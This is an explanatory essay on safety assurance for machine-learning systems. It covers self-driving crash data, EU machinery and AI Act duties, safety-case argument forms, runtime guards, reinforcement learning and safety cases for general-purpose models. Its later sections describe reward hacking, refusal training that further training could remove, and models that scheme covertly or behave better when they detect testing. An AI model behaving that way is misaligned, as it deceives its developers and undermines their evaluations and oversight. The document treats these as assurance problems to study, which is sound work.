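| Crash reports | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury, and 55% lower rate of crashes reported to the police |
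| Crash reports | 56.7 million | Human crash rates for 11 types of crash | Largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All human-driven vehicles | 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Recent vehicles with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury |

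Companies that run automated vehicles must report the vehicles' crashes to NHTSA, but many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported. The first study corrected for this difference in reporting and for differences in vehicles and roads. The insurance study adjusted its human benchmark by postcode area and counted liability claims, which people make when they hold the other party responsible.

The comparison with recent vehicles partly answers the objection that automated cars have a good record because of their new safety equipment. Together, the two insurance comparisons imply that the recent vehicles had about 14 per cent fewer property claims and about 20 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. Newer equipment therefore helps, but Waymo's advantage is much larger.

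The evidence has several limits. Researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can cover every company that reports crashes, but it does not measure how often crashes occur. Waymo's own researchers carried out the two studies of crash reports. The insurance study covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, so it offers little evidence about driving in snow.

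Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. Even with no deaths, that total would fall short of the about 270 million miles needed to compare death rates with the average driver's at 95 per cent confidence.

The record also covers many versions of the software, so it is better evidence about Waymo's development process than about next month's version.

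### A person detector under EU machinery law

Wolny and colleagues, who work for two German federal authorities and the research institute Fraunhofer IESE, show how two EU laws apply to an AI system that detects people near a machine. Such a system might watch the area around a circular saw and stop the blade when somebody's hand comes too close.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, refers to "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning rather than to "artificial intelligence". If the detector keeps learning after its sale, it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government authorises to check products.

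Wolny and colleagues do not consider the detector self-evolving if it is fixed after training. But the regulation has another list, which includes protective devices that detect people. The manufacturer of such a device may still need a notified body if there is no harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard whose products are presumed to conform with the law.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, relies on this result. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product and the product's own law requires third-party assessment. The same fixed detector could therefore be high-risk today and leave that class when a committee finishes a standard, even though the detector would be no less likely to miss a hand.

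Locherer and colleagues read the Machinery Regulation more strictly. They take the rule on notified bodies to cover safety components that use machine learning, but note that neither law defines "self-evolving". The disagreement matters because most developers of safety components freeze their models before sale.

The manufacturer of a self-evolving detector can choose among three routes to approval. In the first, a notified body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then checks its own production. In the other two, the notified body either assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system or examines each unit. Locherer and colleagues also mention a possible shortage of notified bodies able to assess AI safety components.

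### Accuracy duties and the risk duty

The AI Act sets duties about both the risk and the performance of high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and judge the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 15 requires the system to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions.

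The Act does not give a figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. It requires providers to take their risk management into account when they meet the other duties, and to test the system against thresholds they have set in advance. The number in an accuracy requirement should therefore come from the risk analysis.

Suppose that hands come too close to each saw 20 times a day on 220 days a year, and that the detector misses one in 10,000. Its accuracy for hands is 99.99 per cent, but across 1,000 saws it would miss 440 hands a year. If the manufacturer adds a physical guard that blocks 99 per cent of these, about four hands a year still reach a moving blade. The guard does not change the accuracy the manufacturer states under Article 15, but it reduces the risk under Article 9 a hundredfold. The manufacturer must still decide whether four a year is acceptable, and the AI Act contains no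 criterion for this, such as ALARP or a positive risk balance.

Even if a developer completes every item on the list, a notified body may ask for access to the data and the model, request more evidence, and call for retraining if it finds the system inadequate. Under Article 82, authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk to health or safety. Following harmonised standards makes these interventions less likely because it gives a presumption of conformity, but authorities can still act against a dangerous product.

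Wolny and colleagues criticise both laws for lacking a structured argument for why a product that meets their requirements is safe. They think a safety case could connect each legal duty to the evidence that it has been met, though they admit that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Makers of machinery rarely write safety cases, and the main standards for machine safety do not call for them.

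A manufacturer that follows the available guidance also cannot be sure that a notified body will accept its safety case, because researchers have not agreed on how to structure the argument. Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed published safety case for an AI application in machinery, and proposed developing one in public so that others could challenge it.

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gives manufacturers more time to comply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Wolny and colleagues and Locherer and colleagues describe the AI Act before these amendments, so manufacturers will need to check how the amended Act treats machinery.

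## How the two forms of argument relate

Under the AI Act, the accuracy that a person detector must reach is a requirement, but the required figure should come from a risk analysis. Engineers can rewrite an argument from requirements as an argument from risk, and vice versa, but the choice between them still affects what the developer has to do.

### Rewriting each argument as the other

Engineers can turn a risk target into a requirement by adding the word "shall". For example, the factory vehicle's component shall falsely detect a signal to drive on in at most one in 10,000 cases. They can rewrite ALARP the same way, as a requirement that developers shall adopt every safety measure whose cost is not disproportionate. The argument's branch about rain becomes a requirement to detect pedestrians in rain. ISO 21448 already encourages this. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of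 machine-learning* explains that the standard requires an acceptance criterion, such as an accident rate, for each safety goal, and that engineers then refine these criteria and allocate them to subsystems.

The rewriting also works in the other direction, because every safety requirement exists because of some hazard. The stop-sign detector has to recognise signs within 80 metres because there is a limit on how many the car may miss. This would not be a safety requirement if missing a stop sign could never hurt anyone.

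The two authors of that paper, Burton and Herd, connect the two forms mathematically. They treat a requirement on a model M as a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the environment, the model's output must satisfy the guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for all i.

No realistic learned model achieves this for every input, so they replace the contract with a probability:

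P(G | A) ≥ AC.

The probability accounts for how often each input occurs in use, and AC is the acceptance criterion. If AC is 0.9999, the model may violate the guarantees in at most one in 10,000 cases. If AC is 1, the second formula is equivalent to the first, except for inputs that never occur. A conventional software requirement therefore looks like a risk criterion that allows no failures.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, provide a general template for such rewriting. It replaces a claim that the system has some property with a claim that the system meets its requirements, and a side claim has to justify those requirements, as in the reliability paper. If the property is "acceptable risk", the side claim has to include the whole hazard analysis and the choice of acceptance criterion.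 The rewriting therefore moves this work to another part of the safety case without reducing it.

### What changes for the developer

Suppose a car's detector misses a person on an electric scooter during a trial drive, and its written requirements mention only pedestrians and cyclists.

If a detector misses a scooter rider, whether the miss is a gap in the safety argument depends on the argument's form. In an argument from requirements, no requirement covers scooter riders, so the existing evidence still stands and a critic has to challenge the claim that the requirements are complete. An argument with a branch for each source of failure has a gap if no branch explains the miss. For example, the detector may have missed the rider because it relies on moving legs, and a scooter rider's legs are still. In an argument from a numerical target, a single miss only adds one to a total and is not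 itself a gap. The argument fails if the total is too high or if the test sample included too few scooter riders.

The form of the argument also affects who has to fill the gap. A missing requirement usually has to come from the vehicle's engineers, who allocate requirements to the detector. AMLAS makes this division explicit by assuming that the allocated requirements are right. A company that supplies only the detector can therefore truthfully reply that its product meets the specification, even when a requirement is missing. A source of failure missing from the argument is more likely to be the supplier's responsibility, because the supplier knows how it trained the model. If nobody knows how common scooters are, the operator of the vehicles is best placed to find out.

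Suppose the engineers test the detector on 1,000 scooter riders and it misses three. If the requirement is to detect every rider, the developers must correct the detector or get the requirement changed. Hawkins similarly writes that a finding during verification under ISO/PAS 8800 can lead developers to add requirements, change the design or the data, or renegotiate what the vehicle's engineers expect of the component. If there is instead a target of one miss in 100, the detector passes, and the developers can release it without looking at the three images. If the target is one in 1,000, it fails, and they need new test cases after they retrain it.

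These differences remain even if engineers write the risk target as a requirement. For example, a requirement that permits one miss in 100 gives no reason to investigate any particular miss.

### Two ways to trace a requirement

ISO/PAS 8800 allows both kinds of reasoning in a single list of requirements, because developers may trace a refined requirement either to an allocated safety requirement or to a root cause of a functional insufficiency. They may also trace it to an assumption or a critical scenario. They must justify the refined requirements as a reasonable way to achieve the allocated ones or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.

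Hawkins's stop-sign example contains requirements of both kinds. The minimum score in MLR1 comes from the three safety requirements allocated to the detector. MLR2 requires the same score in rain, fog, glare and other conditions, and the choice of these conditions depends partly on where machine learning is fragile. The vehicle's hazard analysis can show that missing a stop sign is dangerous, but it is unlikely to show that a particular kind of network performs poorly in glare.

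An assessor has to check the two kinds of requirement differently. The assessor can check whether the requirements that trace to an allocated requirement are together sufficient to achieve it. When requirements trace to root causes, the assessor has to judge whether the developers have found all the important causes. The tracing rule helps only slightly with this judgement, because an engineer applies it by starting from each requirement and looking for its origin, and so will notice a requirement that serves no purpose but not a cause that nobody listed.

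The specification also calls for evidence of the "absence of unintended functionality and properties". This resembles the fourth premise of the classical argument, which has no separate branch in AMLAS. Hawkins's example tests performance and robustness but does not show how developers would obtain evidence of this absence.

### The same omission on both lists

The same oversight can leave a gap in both forms of argument. Suppose nobody has considered that sunlight reflected from a wet road makes the stop-sign detector fail. An argument from requirements would then lack a robustness requirement, and an argument from sources of failure would lack a triggering condition. Burton and Herd describe unknown triggering conditions as inputs that the training and test data did not take into account, for example because developers thought some feature was irrelevant. Replacing a list of requirements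 with a list of triggering conditions, or the reverse, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. A team may do better to assign the two lists to different people.

A test against a numerical target can catch failures that nobody has listed, but only if the test sample resembles real use. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the actual rate in operation.

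Suppose the detector misses 0.1 per cent of signs in ordinary light and 10 per cent when there are reflections. Reflections occur in 1 per cent of the test images but in 5 per cent of real encounters with signs. The miss rate will be about 0.2 per cent in the test and about 0.6 per cent in real use.

| Test images | 95% confidence interval around the estimate | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11% to 0.29% | 0.6% |
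| 1,000,000 | 0.19% to 0.21% | 0.6% |

A test a hundred times larger gives a much more precise estimate, but the estimate is still wrong by a factor of three.

### Which doubts statistics can handle

Burton and Herd sort such doubts using a hierarchy of uncertainty that Dow published in 2012. The examples in the table apply it to the stop-sign detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | How engineers can deal with it |
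|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | Whether the detector will miss the next sign | Measure the variance |
| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a claim | The interval around a measured miss rate | Calculate statistical confidence |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether reflections are as common in the test as on the road | Use subjective probabilities or evidence theory |
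| 4 | How the parts of the problem are related | Which features of a scene affect the detector | Make qualitative judgements |

Engineers can use ordinary statistics at the first two levels. At the third, they may still quantify their uncertainty, but the result depends on judgement. At the fourth, they can no longer quantify it reliably.

Burton and Herd also grade the uncertainty at each level. It is mild if people have enough information for a precise judgement, severe if they can make only a partial or imprecise one, and ignorance if they have too little information for any judgement. A safety argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, so a narrow confidence interval cannot compensate for ignorance about what affects the detector.

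This limits what an argument from acceptable risk can achieve. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from decisions under uncertainty, where they do not. Burton and Herd think safety assurance should turn decisions under uncertainty into decisions under risk. Engineers who compare a failure rate with a numerical target assume they have already done so.

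In Burton and Herd's analysis of pedestrian recognition, the semantic gap around the word "pedestrian" can leave severe uncertainty or even ignorance at level 4. They suggest restricting the system's environment, continuing to gather observations during use, and requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. At level 3, developers may be unsure whether the properties they measure, such as robustness to noise, cover the weaknesses that would violate the safety requirements.

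Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are hard to test because developers have few real examples of such inputs. Burton and Herd add that developers cannot define "unfamiliar" precisely unless they can fully define the normal inputs.

Burton and Herd conclude that developers may eventually be able to make a convincing argument if the environment is uncertain but they understand the system well, or if the network is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, a convincing argument is "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". A network that imitates a collision-avoidance table seems to fit the second case, and a pedestrian detector on public roads the third.

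This conclusion comes from analysing the argument, not from an experiment, and researchers do not yet have a good measure of how complex a task or an environment is. But it gives developers a sensible approach, which is to start in restricted conditions and lift the restrictions as they collect evidence. Waymo's practice of making a new safety decision before moving into different conditions is broadly consistent with this approach.

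### Recording the doubts

A safety argument can show that a test result supports a claim without showing how much to trust the result. Burton and Herd explain that in 2011 Hawkins and colleagues proposed handling these two matters in separate arguments. The safety argument connects the claims, context and evidence but contains no confidence values. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust those connections. Engineers link the two by marking assurance claim points in the safety argument. These points can concern context, evidence or inference.

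The same kinds of doubt arise in both forms of argument:

| Kind of doubt | Stop-sign detector, from requirements | Factory vehicle, from acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Does the description of the roads include every condition that matters? | Does the factory have the mix of situations that the engineers assumed? |
| Evidence | Are the labels on the test images correct? | Are the test cases independent? |
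| Inference | Will a detector with the required score miss few enough signs? | Does meeting the average target make the risk acceptable for everyone? |

For each point, the confidence argument has to give grounds for the assertion, identify the remaining doubts (the assurance deficits), and show that these doubts are too small to cause concern. This method does not produce an overall confidence figure, and people still have to judge which doubts are small enough. But a reviewer can object to a specific judgement, such as the assumption that the test cases are independent.

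In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that the steps of an argument should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. They acknowledge that this can require more evidence. The framework permits five kinds of step: making a claim more specific, substituting an equivalent claim, dividing a claim into parts, calculating a result, and bringing in evidence.

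Suppose an author shows that a detector works in rain, fog and glare, and concludes that it works in all the conditions it will meet. This step becomes deductive only if the author adds a side claim that no other conditions matter. Someone must then support the side claim or admit that it is an assumption, which makes the question of completeness explicit.

Authors also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that snow blocks the camera. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the fact that all the test drives took place in summer. Developers can respond with new evidence or changes to the argument, or accept the remaining doubt openly. The Adelard templates allow for combining such doubts numerically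 but describe the method of calculation as a research topic. In many cases, engineers would judge whether they have dealt with each doubt adequately.

The goal is indefeasible confidence, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes as a state in which no credible new information would overturn the safety judgement. This standard is very demanding for a pedestrian detector, because a newly discovered triggering condition could overturn that judgement.

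Chen and colleagues, of the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, also point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that a case covers everything relevant. They divide development into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. In each phase they examine people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment, a list adapted from quality control in manufacturing. With at least 18 headings to work through, a team is less likely to forget a whole subject, but it could still write several pages under "environment" without thinking of reflections from a wet road.

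### Asking less of the learned component

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by making safety depend less on the learned component, as *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes. The paper starts from the traditional view that developers of a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are, and how those hazards have been dealt with. Developers cannot understand large neural networks this well. The contrasting "trustworthiness perspective" is that analysis, testing and careful development can provide some assurance about the network itself. AMLAS, the lists of weaknesses and the statistical tests all fit this perspective.

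Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives, and a range of positions between them. They prefer what *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". In this approach, engineers treat the learned component as an untrusted black box and have another component, called a guard or monitor, check it during operation.

An example in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is automatic emergency braking that uses radar and a conventional control system. The guard works in a very narrow operational design domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Suppose it brakes whenever a stationary object ahead is too close. At 30 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

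0.2 × 30 + 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 62 metres

to stop. Engineers can write this rule as a requirement, trace it to the code and test it. The classical argument works for the guard because it does not have to know what the object is.

Such a guard also creates risks. It may brake when the main system was about to steer around the object, or brake so hard that another car hits the vehicle from behind. If false alarms occur once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive two hours a day will make 20 unnecessary emergency stops every day. Someone has to weigh the harm from these stops against the collisions that the guard prevents, so the safety case still needs an argument about risk.

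Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a safety system between the main system and the emergency guard. If the main system identified an object as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the guard would brake hard at the last moment. The intermediate system might treat the object as a possible hazard much earlier and have the car change lanes. It uses machine learning, so engineers cannot fully assure it, but they only need to show that it reduces how often the guard has to act.

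### When the monitor must perceive the world

Radar can detect a solid object in the car's path but not the color of a traffic light, so a guard that stops the car from running red lights needs some other way to perceive them.

Engineers can write a conventional program that simulates each manoeuvre the main system proposes and rejects dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think they can assure such a program to a high standard. But the simulation relies on a model of the car's surroundings built by a learned perception system. If that system mistakes a red light for a green one, the program will let the car drive on. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this does not provide full assurance, since the program protects people from bad decisions but not from mistakes in perception.

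The Adelard templates include a safety monitor with three guards, for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. The safety case also has to justify that the guards are sufficient together. In a car, the environmental guard might check whether the fog is too dense for the detector. That check requires either a sensor that measures fog reliably or another learned component.

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly accepted that a guard might itself use AI, because perception is difficult without it. They want such a guard to be diverse, meaning different enough from the main system that the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the main system misses one red light in 1,000 and the guard misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one light in 100,000. But if low sun causes most of the errors, and the guard misses half the lights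 the main system misses, both will miss one in 2,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but that the benefit is hard to demonstrate or estimate in a particular case. Testers of the red-light guard need to know how often it works when the main system has failed. Collecting 1,000 such failures would require recording about a million red lights.

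A car could also have several emergency guards for different conditions, such as highways and city streets, and a selector that chooses between them to limit false alarms. The selector would probably use machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to assure with the methods of the trustworthiness perspective. That is plausible, but the selector still needs its own safety argument, because it could switch off the guard the car needs if it misclassifies a city street as a highway.

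In the longer term, the hope is that engineers will be able to assure the car's model of its surroundings. Conventional perception starts with an image and infers which objects are present. In predictive processing, the system instead uses its current model to predict what the sensors will report, then adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors. Small errors suggest that the world is changing as expected. A large error, such as one caused by an obstacle suddenly appearing, triggers a slower, more thorough analysis.

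The prediction errors would give the car a continuous check on its model, but the check could fail if the predictions and the processed sensor data contain the same mistake. For example, if the model omits a pedestrian and the network that interprets the camera image also misses them, the prediction error may be small. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as a research challenge.

For now, engineers who want a guard against running red lights still have to make an argument about a learned component, but they can give that component an easier task than general perception. For example, the guard could use a map to determine where to look for a traffic light, and treat any light as red unless it was clearly green. This would cause some unnecessary stops and miss temporary lights that are not on the map. But the task would be much closer to the simple, well-defined kind for which Burton and Herd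 think a convincing argument may be possible, even with an opaque network.

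## Learned systems whose task cannot be specified in parts

A pedestrian detector or an emergency guard does one narrow job, so engineers can work out what the larger system needs from it. The tasks of other learned systems are harder to divide. An agent trained by trial and error learns a whole course of action, a single network may turn camera images directly into steering commands, and a general-purpose language model has no fixed job.

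### A reward instead of right answers

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, so that the total reward increases. Nobody labels the right action for each situation, and it is often unknown.

The draft aviation standard ED-324 leaves reinforcement learning out. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the six stages of AMLAS to it under the name AMLAS-RL:

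| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Engineers judge sequences of actions instead of single answers, so the requirements stay close to those for the whole system. They also mark the requirements that conflict with the agent's goal |
| 3. Data | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three data sets |
| 4. Learning | Developers design the reward and record it in the development log |
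| 5. Verification | Testers look for unsafe behaviour directly, because a high reward does not rule it out |
| 6. Deployment | The log of errors records the sequences of actions that led to them |

Developers usually train agents in a simulator because agents need so many trials. The four properties of good data then apply to the simulator. It is accurate if it reproduces real physics, complete if it covers the operating environment, and relevant if its simulated sensors resemble the real ones. Balance means that the training plan makes the agent explore widely and revisit situations where appropriate.

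The example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. There is one obstacle, there are eight unsafe zones that could damage the load, and the vehicle's energy runs out after 250 time steps. The vehicle must:

- reach its destination with energy left on at least 60 per cent of missions
- spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones
- collide with the obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions.

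The agent controls the vehicle completely, so these requirements apply to it unchanged. The developers reward it for getting closer to the destination and penalise it for collisions and time in unsafe zones. A separate team then runs its own trials and uses a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

| | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random verification (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking |
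|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

When the vehicle starts 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle, it fails to meet two of the three limits, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3. These extra trials were well chosen, because a real vehicle whose loading bay stood beside a pillar would start every mission in the condition where it performs worst.

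The other results are weaker than they look. With 602 arrivals in 1,000 trials, the true rate could be between about 57 and 63 per cent. It would have taken about 626 arrivals to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is above 60 per cent. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages across missions. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16, and a fifth of all missions would break the limit.

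About 32 per cent of missions in the internal test ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, which means the vehicle ran out of energy. Successful missions took only 89 steps on average, so the vehicle probably gets stuck, and a larger battery would not help much.

The published reward formula also mistakenly subtracts a negative penalty, which would encourage collisions. The published formulas for the model checker swap the codes for arriving and colliding, so they require a collision on at least 60 per cent of missions. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions, but rewards and formal properties are also specifications that somebody has to validate.

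Testers can still gather good evidence for the premise that the software meets its requirements, by counting arrivals and collisions over whole missions. For the premise about refinement, developers have to show that the reward expresses the requirements, even though the requirements reach the agent unchanged. An agent can earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the vehicle might learn always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. Testers can look for such behaviour but have no systematic way to show that none is left, so the premise that the software does nothing harmful beyond its requirements lacks evidence.

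An argument from a numerical risk target also suits this vehicle, since each mission is a natural unit to count. Its weak point is the simulator, which Imrie and colleagues assume captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. The model checker cannot test this assumption, because its probabilities come from 5,000 simulated trials. Imrie and colleagues plan a demonstration with a physical robot.

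### One network from camera to steering

Engineers could derive a requirement for the stop-sign detector because separate software decided when to brake. If one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, it has no output that means "stop sign", so nobody can measure how often it detects one. When such a car fails to stop at a sign, engineers cannot tell from the network's outputs whether it missed the sign or detected it and still produced the wrong action.

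Developers could add a second output that reports signs, but a requirement on that output would not constrain the driving, because the network might report a sign without braking for it or brake for a sign it does not report. Engineers can still require the whole car to stop at stop signs, but they can't divide that requirement among its parts.

This requires far more testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails at no more than one junction in a million, testers need about three million junctions without a failure. If the car failed only when two subsystems failed together, and their failures were independent, each could be allowed to fail at one junction in 1,000. About 3,000 failure-free trials of each subsystem would then be enough, along with evidence of independence.

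Vision-language-action (VLA) models extend this design. A single model receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and a written explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a camera-based VLA model. Accepting instructions creates a new kind of hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

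Their method, RAISE, begins with the hazard analysis that car makers already use. For SimLingo, this analysis covers five functions, such as processing information from the camera "properly" and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine scenarios, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. It identifies what would happen if a function failed in each scenario, and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. RAISE adds a list of "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

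Where a conventional safety case would have requirements for perception, the one by Yu and colleagues has two argument patterns about instructions. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern breaks its claim down by scenario, such as a car at an intersection, until engineers can find evidence for the smallest claims. The safety case needs both patterns because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first claim. Yu and colleagues justify the pattern for safe instructions partly by the penalty points that the car would otherwise collect in the simulator. A better reason is that on a real road, it could be dangerous to ignore a safe instruction, such as one to pull over because the car is filling with smoke.

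These patterns still depend on perception. Whether the instruction "reverse" is dangerous depends on what is behind the car, and a network that misses a child there will treat the instruction as safe. The semantic gap also remains, but it now concerns the meaning of "dangerous" rather than "pedestrian". Yu and colleagues say the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context, so people have to label instructions explicitly as safe or dangerous.

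Under RAISE, engineers do not have to limit how often the car may obey a dangerous instruction. Suppose that 10,000 cars each receive ten instructions a day and that one instruction in 1,000 is dangerous. If the cars reject 99 per cent of the dangerous instructions, they will obey one a day on average. The safety case needs an acceptance criterion to determine whether that rate is tolerable.

Engineers can still analyse the hazards of a car whose driving software is not divided into parts, although the nine scenarios are all manoeuvres and do not include fog or darkness. They can refine requirements only to the level of the whole vehicle's behaviour, and they have little evidence about hidden functions. A positive risk balance can be applied to this car as easily as to any other, because crash rates can be measured however the software is divided. But the safety case for SimLingo covers only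 driving in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, so it does not compare SimLingo with human drivers on real roads.

### Models without a fixed task

A general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. Developers train such models with simple objectives, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what they can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why engineers cannot rely on breaking down a specification. A model's abilities also change with its prompts, further training and the tools people connect to it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not control when the model changes.

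The model has no operational design domain either, because users decide what to do with it. Safety cases therefore start from domains of harm. These are narrower than the dimensions in Fraunhofer's catalogue and include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act against their developers' intentions. In each domain, the safety case's author makes a claim about what the model can do or about what prevents anyone from using a dangerous ability.

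The simplest claim, called inability, is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that a model had not crossed certain capability thresholds, and that this argument would become less useful as models improved. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) already mentions model releases that have triggered higher security levels. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developers must argue that the ability will not lead to unacceptable harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates sixteen example arguments, including monitoring, for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and gives none of them the top rating on all three.

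A safety argument can easily mistake a model's refusal to do something for an inability to do it. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims that rest on external controls, such as a model having no internet connection, from claims that rest on the model itself. Their example of the second kind is the claim that a model cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, supported by training that makes it refuse forbidden requests in the tested scenarios. But a model that refuses may still be able to cause such harm, and further training could remove the refusal.

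*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts claims about a model inside a wider safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with matters such as privacy and equity, an integrated one connects the technical argument to the social and ethical ones, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including attention to context. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt arguments from *Safety Cases*. Under this approach, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is evidence about the model, but the safety case must still connect that evidence to harm in a particular setting.

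### One threshold in two roles

For the stop-sign detector, the requirement and the acceptance criterion were separate. A capability threshold often plays both parts:

| | Stop-sign detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Detect signs in 95 per cent of frames | Stay below a capability threshold, or have stated safeguards above it |
| Origin of the requirement | A limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles | The developer's judgement of which abilities would be dangerous |
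| Acceptance criterion | A comparison with a careful human driver | The same threshold, a comparison with an earlier model, or a decision by whoever is responsible for the risk |

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, compare thresholds such as Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels to safety integrity levels. The analogy is helpful because both kinds of level determine how much protection is necessary. But industry standards usually support integrity levels, while developers set capability levels themselves under voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues count deriving safety requirements among the most significant challenges for advanced AI because no established regulations or standards exist to derive them from.

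A test score below a threshold may not show that the risk is low. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. If a model raises this chance to one in 10,000, the expected rate rises from one success every thousand years to one every hundred. A developer who reports that the model solved 12 of 100 laboratory problems, below a threshold of 20, has not shown which of these rates to expect.

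Safety cases often leave out this step. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument in between. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI safety cases, and found that they often compared a system with a baseline without saying how safe the baseline was or setting a numerical limit. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. Yet one of Lee and colleagues' own examples accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25, without explaining what harm either number represents.

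Developers have published figures that look more like a risk argument. According to Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Deliberative alignment trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Feakins and colleagues describe this result as an implicit argument from risk reduction, in which the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

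A tenfold reduction is valuable, but the remaining 1 per cent was measured in tests. Suppose a model performs ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 gives it an opportunity like those in the tests. At a rate of 1 per cent, it would act on about one of these 100 opportunities each day. The estimate would be too low if the model behaved better when it could tell it was being tested. Judging whether 1 per cent is low enough requires knowing how often such opportunities arise and how much harm each covert act could do.

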